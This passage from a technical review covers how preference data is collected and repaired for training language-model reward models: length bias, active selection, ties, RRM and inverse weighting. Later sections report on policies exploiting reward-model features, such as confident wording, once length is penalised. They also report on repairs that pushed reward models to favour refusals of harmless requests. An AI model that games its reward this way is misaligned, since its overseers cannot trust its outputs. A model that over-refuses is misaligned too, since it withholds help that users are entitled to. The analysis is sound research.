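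Researchers have used similar designs to study judges and readers, but apparently not to compare reward models trained on controlled and ordinary data. *Style Over Substance* (2023) varied the length of answers and the factual errors in them. GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones, by a margin that corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. Experts showed the least bias towards length. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) crossed correct and incorrect chatbot answers with three lengths and measured how accurately people responded. People were more accurate with medium answers than with short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit. If preferences follow a similar pattern, a design with only two lengths could miss the peak.

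### Can edits change only one thing?

A symbol is easy to change without affecting anything else. Moya and colleagues inserted small blue diamonds into safe responses, then made tied pairs by deleting only the diamonds. Length is harder to change on its own because longer answers often carry more information, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* points out, and because a rewrite can sound unnatural.

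There is some evidence that careful edits can change surface features without affecting quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used a language model to rewrite answers with a different length, sentiment or use of authority, and a human check found no measurable change in perceived quality. But its worked example is a simple multiple-choice question, which leaves little room for an edit to make the answer worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that edits meant to change a relevant quality can inadvertently change surface features too.

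A team can rewrite both answers, making one longer and the other shorter, so that neither has the advantage of being untouched. It should also ask separate raters to score the quality of each version. If the scores differ, the comparison doesn't measure length alone.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues for pairs that differ in as few ways as possible, because this leaves fewer spurious differences that could explain the label. However, if length never differs within a pair, the labels provide no information about length, and a reward model can keep whatever length preference it inherited from pretraining. The two-by-two layout avoids this by deliberately varying length.

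Designers can balance a feature by hand only if they know about it. Randomly assigning raters to prompts balances even unknown rater characteristics on average, but it doesn't help with features that change along with an edit. For example, if the longer versions also contain more lists, randomly choosing which version to show won't separate the effect of length from the effect of lists. Raters' explanations and automatic feature discovery can reveal some of these features, but neither is guaranteed to find them all.

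### Choosing comparisons with known probabilities

A team that selects comparisons before labelling can give each candidate a known, nonzero chance of being selected and record that chance for every candidate, including those it doesn't select. The features of a comparison still affect whether it enters the dataset, but the team knows by how much and can correct for it. The main drawback is that the team has to label some comparisons that look uninformative.

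Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, compute such probabilities in advance. They extend the D-optimal design described earlier to questions with several answers. Let $A_i$ contain the feature gaps between the answers to question $i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance of asking that question. Their method, Dope, chooses the probabilities that maximise

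$$\log\det\Big(\sum_i \pi_i A_i A_i^{\top}\Big)$$

They prove that these probabilities also minimise the largest uncertainty about the reward gaps in any one question.

On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset with several answers per question, Dope needed 150 rankings to order the answers as well as the closest competing method did with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 rankings, while the closest methods, including random sampling, needed 1,000. But Mukherjee and colleagues simulated all the rankings from the same kind of reward that Dope assumes, so the experiments couldn't reveal the bias that active selection can cause when the reward model has the wrong form. Liu and colleagues add that these designs often rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate those approximations are for deep networks.

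An optimal design can also give many questions no chance of being selected. With $d$ features, some optimal design always uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ questions. The experiment on Anthropic's data had 36 features, so 666 of its 2,000 questions would have been enough for an optimal design. Later corrections cannot recover the kinds of comparison that such a design leaves out.

The remedy is to draw a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions uniformly at random and the rest from the optimal design. The questions from the optimal design still provide a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the original information, so matching the original precision takes at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as many labels. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, that is at most 25% more labels.

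### Do random samples waste labels?

In a random audit sample, neither the comparison nor its label affects whether a record is kept. A reasonable objection is that many of the sampled comparisons will be easy and contribute little to the reward model's training. Mukherjee and colleagues give an extreme example in which only one question in a large collection is informative about a certain feature. If the collection has 1,000 questions, 1,000 random draws will include that question only once on average.

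The evidence on the size of this waste is mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its selection method produced reward models that chose better responses from sets of eight. The gains over D-optimal design were smaller than those over another active method, and reward models judged the responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection at equal budgets while a language model generated its own candidates, and found that random selection was hard to beat. In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Du and colleagues, random selection led to twice the policy regret of D-optimal design but almost the same accuracy on human choices.

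Even where active selection trains a better model, a team still needs random comparisons to evaluate it. A method that selects uncertain cases will rarely find comparisons on which the reward model is confident and wrong. A random sample will include some of these among the comparisons that seem easy.

### Keeping what teams usually discard

A team can keep the records it would otherwise delete and mark each with the reason for its exclusion. Whether a record appears in the stored data then no longer depends on its label, even if the team later filters the data for training. The team has already paid for the labels, so the extra cost is mainly storing them and protecting raters' identities.

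Ties are a large part of what filtering removes. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues, and 22% of their ratings were ties. The raters agreed 47.4% of the time with ties included and 65.1% with ties excluded, so a dataset without ties would make them look more decisive than they were. The two automatic judges called ties in only 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, so replacing people with these judges would also lose most of the ties.

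Storing each annotator's label shows how much annotators disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. If a team stores only the majority's choice, a unanimous verdict looks the same as a three-to-two split. The filter for HelpSteer3-Preference dropped up to two labels per comparison. Keeping those labels and marking them as filtered out would have preserved evidence of how much tastes differed.

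### Comparing answers to different prompts

Most preference datasets compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the prompts to match. A rater could compare a recipe written for one user with travel advice written for another.

They argue that larger differences are easier to judge. Suppose that rewards for answers to one prompt have variance 1 and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Raters will then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt about 67.5% of the time. If average rewards also vary between prompts with variance 1, raters will choose the better of two answers to different prompts about 72.5% of the time.

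Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons against same-prompt ones, using 40,000 comparisons, six language models and both halves of HH-RLHF. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of many responses. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results, especially when the two answers in a same-prompt pair were close in quality. The advantage shrank when the same-prompt pairs matched the best answer with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had reward gaps about as small as pairs chosen to be similar, so the benefit could be common in practice.

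However, existing reward models supplied the labels, with simulated noise added. People may find it much harder to judge whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice.

Cross-prompt comparisons can improve overlap by adding new combinations of features, but they can also introduce a confounder. Anything a prompt adds equally to both answers cancels when they share that prompt, but not when their prompts differ. If some prompts lead to answers that are both longer and better, the length and quality gaps will therefore correlate across prompts. The correlation is 0.5 if the prompt and the independent noise contribute equally to the variation in each feature, as in the earlier example with responses from different models. Cross-prompt comparisons are therefore better suited to a team whose responses are too similar than to one worried about length bias.

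### A plan for 10,000 labels

No published study appears to have compared a full design of this kind with ordinary collection. The following split is an example, and a team with different aims should change it.

| Part | Items | Labels | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection with recorded probabilities | 8,000 | 8,000 | Train the reward model |
| Random audit sample | 1,000 | 1,000 | Estimate win rates and test the reward model |
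| Random items labelled once by each of two pools | 500 | 1,000 | Estimate average differences between pools |

Suppose the team has 100,000 candidate comparisons, and its current reward model marks 10,000 of them as informative. The team selects each informative comparison with a 62% probability and each of the others with a 2% probability, for an average of 8,000 comparisons. If the longer response wins 65% of the informative comparisons and 54% of the others, it will win 62.5% of those selected. Weighting each selected comparison by the inverse of its recorded selection probability lowers this to 55.1%, which is the rate across all 100,000.

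The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, about what 2,200 labels on randomly chosen examples would give. So active selection makes the 8,000 labels less useful for measuring an average, even if it makes them more useful for training.

The win rate in the random audit sample should also be about 55%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If it is 50% instead, the recorded probabilities may be wrong, or a later filter may have changed the active part. The team should keep the audit labels out of training so that it can also use them to measure the reward model's accuracy.

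The crossed items show whether one pool prefers longer responses more than the other. If the two pools' labels differ on 32% of items, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 if each pool had judged a different set of 500. But with only one label from each pool on an item, the team can't tell whether a disagreement comes from taste or noise. Collecting a second label from each pool on 100 of the items would take 200 more labels and provide a baseline for how often labels from the same pool disagree.

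This plan doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers may also be better, even in the random sample. To isolate it, the team could move about 400 labels from the active part to controlled pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. It should keep those pairs out of the pool it draws the audit sample from, since they don't represent the responses its models normally produce.

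## How far can a biased dataset be repaired?

A team that inherits a finished dataset can't randomise who judged what, but it can still reweight the records, add comparisons, change labels or correct the reward model after training. Since a real preference and a selection rule can produce identical records, each of these repairs relies on information from outside the dataset.

| What the team must know | Repair | How it can fail |
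|---|---|---|
| Each record's selection probability | Weight records by the inverse of that probability | Some kinds of record had little or no chance of surviving |
| The surface feature, and that raters don't care about it | Add edited responses, or subtract the feature's effect from the reward | The correction also removes quality that comes with the feature |
| That the artefact doesn't depend on the prompt | Add comparisons with responses to other prompts | Some real faults don't depend on the prompt either |
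| Which pairs are equally good | Train on those pairs with random labels | The pairs differ in quality |
| How raters' tastes overlap, or what a good benchmark score looks like | Learn a representation without the artefact, or reweight towards the benchmark | The assumption about raters or the benchmark is wrong |

### Weighting by selection probability

Suppose raters judged 1,000 comparisons, and the longer and shorter responses won 500 each. A filter then kept every win by a longer response, but kept each win by a shorter one with probability 0.2. The final dataset has 500 wins by longer responses and about 100 by shorter ones, so the longer response wins about 83% of the time.

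Inverse weighting multiplies each record's loss by one over its selection probability $s_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Counting each of the 100 surviving wins by shorter responses five times restores the original 500 to 500 split. This works on average for any filter with known, nonzero survival probabilities, because a record that survives with probability $s_i$ and counts $1/s_i$ times if it survives has an expected weight of 1.

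Weighting makes the estimate less precise because 100 of the 600 comparisons now determine half of the result. The weighted win rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, about the same as a random sample of 333 comparisons would give.

Very small probabilities of being kept make the estimate unusable. If each win by a shorter response had been kept with probability 0.002, about one of the 500 would remain, with a weight of 500. If one remains, the estimate is right. If two remain, the shorter response seems to win 67% of the time, and if none remain, which happens 37% of the time, it seems never to win. Capping the weight at 10 would steady the estimate but leave it badly wrong, with the shorter response seeming to win 2% of the time if one win remains and 4% if two do.

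Reweighting cannot help when a type of example had zero probability of being kept. The fifty-word check removed all 20 wins by responses of under fifty words and kept the other 40 wins by shorter responses. Giving those 40 a weight of 1.5 restores an even split between wins by shorter and longer responses overall, but every response of under fifty words in the data still loses.

Filtering with an automatic judge causes the same problem throughout the dataset if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same comparison, because each possible record then has a selection probability of 1 or 0. The team needs the records with probability 0, so it can repair the dataset only if it stored them and can put them back. Inverse weighting is therefore best suited to random selection with recorded probabilities. Even then, it may not produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights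 that removed the bias from active selection, but the weights did not improve their neural networks.

### Correcting for a known feature

If a team has no selection probabilities but suspects length, it can measure how the reward rises with length and subtract that:

$$r'(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - g\,L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the response's length and $g$ is the slope from a regression of reward on length. The correction can make an accurate reward model worse. Suppose the model measures quality perfectly and gives length no weight, and that quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The slope is then 0.6, so after the correction, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one scores 0.6 lower.

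Such a correction can also look successful while making things worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* retests a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval responses pooled together, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But reward models are used to rank responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four more recent models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than the original ones. On primary-school maths problems, all five ended up with positive correlations. The pooled figure does not show this because it mixes differences between prompts with differences within them.

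The method's developers had reported better results, with policies trained on the corrected rewards gaining about 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate. In the retest, using the corrected rewards to pick the best of 64 responses raised this win rate for two reward models and lowered it for two others.

Another option is to balance the dataset, for example by dropping comparisons that the longer response won until longer and shorter responses win equally often. Balancing is itself a selection rule that depends on the label. If longer responses won 60% of comparisons, dropping a third of those wins adds a selection term of $-0.41$ to the log-odds. This corrects the data if a filter had added 0.41, but it removes a real preference if the imbalance arose because raters prefer longer answers.

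According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, when Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions, by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Bu and colleagues measured a drop of only 3.2 points from the same repair on the same data, but a policy trained on the balanced data lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%. A policy trained with their own method, which lets the prompt determine how much length counts, won 37% and lost 28% against a policy trained on the uncorrected reward, and gave shorter responses. We would expect these results if length matters for some tasks and not for others.

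Counterfactual augmentation keeps the original records and adds edited ones. A team might lengthen the losing response without improving it and keep the label, so that the new record shows a shorter response winning. Or it might pair a response with a lengthened copy of itself and record a tie. In one such study, by Kim and colleagues, which used only one small language model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which has a language model identify the qualities that matter for each question before editing, raised this rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Its repaired reward model was also 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to select refusals of harmless requests.

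Augmentation relies on edits that preserve quality, which is hard to guarantee when the edits change length. It also relies on the team being right that raters are indifferent to the feature. If raters would choose the longer copy 55% of the time, recording a tie erases a real preference, and the team can't detect that from a better benchmark score.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Teams often suspect that a dataset contains artefacts they can't list. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues assume only that an artefact doesn't depend on the prompt. In their causal graph, how well a response fits its prompt affects the label, and artefacts may also affect it. An ordinary dataset may not be enough to tell whether they do, so the method adds comparisons in which artefacts can't predict the winner.

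For each comparison, the method draws two others at random, which supplies four responses to other prompts. It keeps the original prompt and builds 14 new comparisons:

- Each of the two original responses beats each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight comparisons.
- Any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six.

Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the original comparisons. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, the response on the right topic wins whatever its length, so the longer response wins half of them on average. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer response wins $(0.6+14\times0.5)/15=50.7\%$ of the enlarged dataset. Any advantage for bold text, emojis or a stock opening phrase would shrink in the same way, even if nobody had identified those features.

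Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons. Most of the comparisons they added were too easy to be very useful for training, so they ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million comparisons, including the original ones. They then trained a second reward model on these, also starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, and compared the two on RewardBench.

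| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

A policy trained with RRM's scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model's scores, and it wrote responses that were 29% shorter. In another test, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning responses in the training data. When the two reward models later picked the best of several responses, RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

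The ties contributed little. Without them, the win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, was slightly higher. Most of the gain came from comparing responses on the right topic with responses on the wrong one.

That may also help explain the four-point fall in reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect maths and code less, so there was less to repair. But in half of the new comparisons, the preferred response is one that was rejected in its original comparison. A wrong solution to the right problem is then labelled better than a correct solution to a different problem. That label is reasonable, but it teaches the model about topic rather than correctness.

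Methods published since RRM (2024) have mostly made narrower changes. The work on causal rubrics edits only chosen qualities, which keeps both responses on topic. Tie training uses pairs with the same content, whereas two borrowed responses usually differ in content as well as style. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that Liu and colleagues measured no artefact other than length in the trained policy's responses, so their results can't show whether another one became more common.

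### Training on ties

Tie training uses pairs of equally good responses that differ in a surface feature, and picks the winner of each pair by coin flip. Suppose the reward model scores the longer response in a pair 1 point higher. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the longer response wins the coin flip and 1.31 if it loses. The average is 0.81, whereas scoring both responses equally would add 0.69. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing the weight on length. The weight on quality doesn't affect the loss on these pairs, because the two responses in each pair are equally good.

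The straight-line approximation from the analysis by Moya and colleagues shows how strong the effect is. As before, $A$, $B$ and $K$ are the average squared quality gap, the average squared length gap and the average of their product, and $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_L$ are the average gaps between winner and loser. If a team adds $t$ ties for each ordinary comparison, with an average squared length gap of $T$, the weight on length becomes

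$$w_L = \frac{2\,(A\mu_L - K\mu_Q)}{A\,(B+tT)-K^2}$$

Ties enlarge the denominator and leave the numerator alone, so they shrink the weight on length without ever reaching zero.

If the supposed ties differ in quality, random labels also train the model to treat quality as irrelevant. If these pairs have an average squared quality gap of $D$, $A$ becomes $A+tD$ in both the numerator and the denominator. The table continues the earlier example, in which raters give quality a weight of 0.4 and length none, and a filter adds 0.1 per unit of length. Here there is one tie for each ordinary comparison, and $T=1$.

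| Pairs added | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Exact ties | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Small quality gaps ($D=0.1$) | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Quality gaps as large as in ordinary comparisons ($D=1$) | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the repair has halved the weight on quality and slightly raised the weight on length. Length still correlates with quality in the ordinary comparisons, so its higher weight partly makes up for the lower weight on quality.

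Moya and colleagues found that near-ties worked well in a simulation where quality gaps had a variance of 0.1 and surface-feature gaps had a variance of 5, but real pairs may not match that ratio. A team that isn't sure its paired responses are equally good could use raters' labels instead of coin flips. If the responses are equally good and raters don't care how they differ, those labels will still be close to random.

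Exact ties raise the weight on quality above the true 0.40, because quality correlates with length and picks up some of the weight that length would otherwise get. This does no harm in this example, but if formatting were the correlated feature, the extra weight would go to formatting instead.

In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues trained on a mixture of about 70% ties and 30% ordinary comparisons. Accuracy stayed at 92% on familiar data, but rose from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant features no longer tracked a hotel's value, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. In their neural-network simulation, making a quarter of the data ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to 70%.

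### Which ties are worth adding?

Seven ties for every three comparisons is a lot of extra training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues ask which ties do the most good. If the trained model gives the two responses in a tie a score gap of $m$, the tie pushes against the spurious weights with a strength proportional to

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{|m|}{2}\right)$$

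A tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally, and the effect levels off when the score gap is large. The simplest selection rule is therefore to rank ties by score gap and keep those with the largest gaps. Another rule needs more computation because it also estimates how the rest of the model would respond to each tie. In log-linear models, that estimate correctly predicted whether adding a single tie would raise or lower spurious reliance 99.8% of the time.

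The team tested both rules by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on two tasks. The first was a new version of the hotel choices. In the second, the safe response was always the right choice, but it usually contained more small blue diamonds than the unsafe one. The table shows accuracy on test data that reversed these correlations.

| | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score gaps | All 2,000 ties |
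|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Diamonds | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel data was 30.5%. The simple rule did about as well as the expensive one on hotels and better on diamonds.

On the diamond task, training on all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on data like the original training set, but raised it from 71.1% to 84.0% on data where the diamonds carried no information. The drop does not necessarily mean the model got worse, because the diamonds do help to identify the safe response in the original data, so ignoring them can lower accuracy there.

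Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a repair has worked. When the team added ties to a model that had already finished training, accuracy without informative diamonds rose to 81.7%, but the model became more sensitive to removing diamonds from a response, with the average squared score gap rising from 20.7 to 24.7. Training from scratch with the same ties reduced the gap to 0.7.

In these experiments, the team made the ties itself and knew that the responses were equal in quality. In a pool of natural near-ties, a large score gap might mean that one response really is better. The selection rule would then favour the most damaging false ties. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

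### What if the team can't name the artefact or find ties?

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the spurious part of a text from the rest before training a reward model. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response, and prove that a model can recover the non-spurious variables in two situations.

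In the first case, the team can measure a stand-in for the artefact, such as length, and the non-spurious variables are defined as those statistically independent of it. The proof also requires that changing the stand-in's value changes the probability of any event that involves the spurious variables. The independence assumption is a serious limitation. If longer responses tend to be better, or if a selection rule has made quality and length correlate, then a variable that carries this quality isn't independent of length. It therefore counts as spurious under this definition, and the method would discard it.

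In the second situation there is no stand-in, but the dataset has many raters with varied tastes. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. Under further conditions on how much the variables and weights vary, a model can recover the variables that all raters use. These are the non-spurious variables only if every rater cares about every non-spurious variable and no spurious variable affects all raters.

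A taste for lists shared by most but not all raters would therefore count as spurious. But if a filter such as the fifty-word check applied to all raters, it could add the same length effect to everyone's labels. Length would then seem to matter to all of them, and the method would keep it. The approach is better at removing individual raters' quirks than at undoing a collection procedure that treated everyone alike. Ng and colleagues developed their practical method mainly for such quirks, and *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the evidence for it as small or synthetic.

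A team can also skip the question of causes and say what it wants the reward model to do. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweight comparisons by their susceptibilities, which measure how much a benchmark score would change if a comparison counted slightly more in training. To estimate these, they sample many slightly different versions of the trained reward model. If versions that fit a given comparison better also do better on the hardest questions of RM-Bench, the method gives that comparison more weight. More precisely, the susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a comparison is

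$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_{\text{comparison}} - \ell_{\text{average}}\big]$$

where each $\ell$ is a training loss and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. The team then specifies a target, solves for the weights that should produce it if effects are roughly linear, and trains again.

The target was better results where style favours the wrong answer and worse results where it favours the right answer. The gap in accuracy between those two parts of RM-Bench shrank from 45 to 17 points, while overall accuracy barely changed. A more detailed target, with separate goals for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety question, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

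Susceptibility weights resemble inverse weights only in how the team applies them. Inverse weights depend on how records entered the dataset and are meant to recover what raters chose, whereas susceptibility weights depend on the benchmark and would push a reward model towards it even if the raters disagreed with the benchmark.

The first target also lowered accuracy by 44 points on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, in cases where the right answer had the advantage in style. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had given these comparisons less weight because the longer response won, which taught the model to favour refusals.

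### Changing the labels

LMArena users strongly dislike refusals. Movva and colleagues relabelled up to 1,000 comparisons in which users had voted for a harmful response, and accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

The relabelling may not have removed an artefact. The voters had usually asked for the harmful content themselves and preferred the response that supplied it. If they would vote the same way again, their votes record a real preference, and the relabelling overrides it. The developer may have good reasons for that, such as the danger to other people, but the new labels reflect the developer's judgement, not the voters'.

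Some of the dislike of refusals could still be due to which users chose to vote. Relabelling would bring the data closer to users' preferences if most of a random sample of users, including non-voters, preferred the refusal, but would move it further away if most preferred the harmful answer.

In either case, the team should keep the original votes and mark the changed labels. Otherwise, later users could conclude that LMArena visitors like refusals. The team should also test the new reward model on harmless requests, since the susceptibility experiment shows how easily a repair can make a reward model favor refusals too much.

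### Correcting one feature can strengthen another

A repair that reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature can make the policy exploit a second feature more. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this problem and explains how it arises even when the repair leaves the second feature's weight unchanged.

Suppose that in the reference model's responses, length and confident wording are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of $-0.5$, perhaps because longer answers have more room for caveats. The reward model gives each feature a weight of 0.1, and the penalty $\tau$ is 0.1. With the best-policy formula from earlier, training shifts the average of each feature by

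$$\frac{\text{its own weight} + \text{correlation}\times\text{the other feature's weight}}{\tau}$$

| Weights in the reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on both | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length removed, 0.1 on confidence | −0.5 | +1.0 |

While the reward favoured both length and confidence, each limited how far the other could rise. Removing the weight on length lets confidence rise twice as far. If the correlation between them were $+0.5$ instead, the same repair would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. Whether a repair backfires therefore depends on the language model the team trains as well as on the reward model.

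*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same reward model with the same repair can lead to success, success with side effects, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference model. Every score on a fixed set of test responses is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. To tell the cases apart, a team has to use the repaired reward to train a policy or select responses, and then measure several features of the result. The paper recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different reference models.

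Its main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each penalty. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
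| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that the damage came from a shift towards confident wording. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have hurt accuracy directly, for instance by making the model less likely to work through a question before answering. Repeating the experiment with an added penalty on unwarranted confidence would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered at the same response length, the shift in confidence would be the more likely cause.

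The same paper surveys 30 published repairs and finds that none has enough evidence to show it removed a bias without side effects. Five lowered the quality of responses in at least one setting, in some cases only in the paper's own retests. Another twelve improved quality, but too few other features of the resulting policy were measured to rule out side effects. For the remaining thirteen, the repair's effect on policy quality wasn't isolated. The missing evidence doesn't mean that these 25 repairs failed. The paper's standard is also strict, since it counts any change in another spurious feature as a side effect, even a decrease.

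The argument is strongest against length penalties, curves or slopes subtracted from a reward, and datasets balanced on one feature, especially when the only evidence is a benchmark score. It also applies to ties that vary one feature, as the rise in the weight on quality showed. It applies more loosely to RRM and susceptibility weighting, which don't single out a feature, though both can shift the model's reliance on features in ways nobody measured.

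Inverse weighting with correct probabilities, or putting discarded records back, undoes a filter's effect on every feature, including features nobody has thought of. The policy may still change in unexpected ways, and any bias present before the filter will remain.
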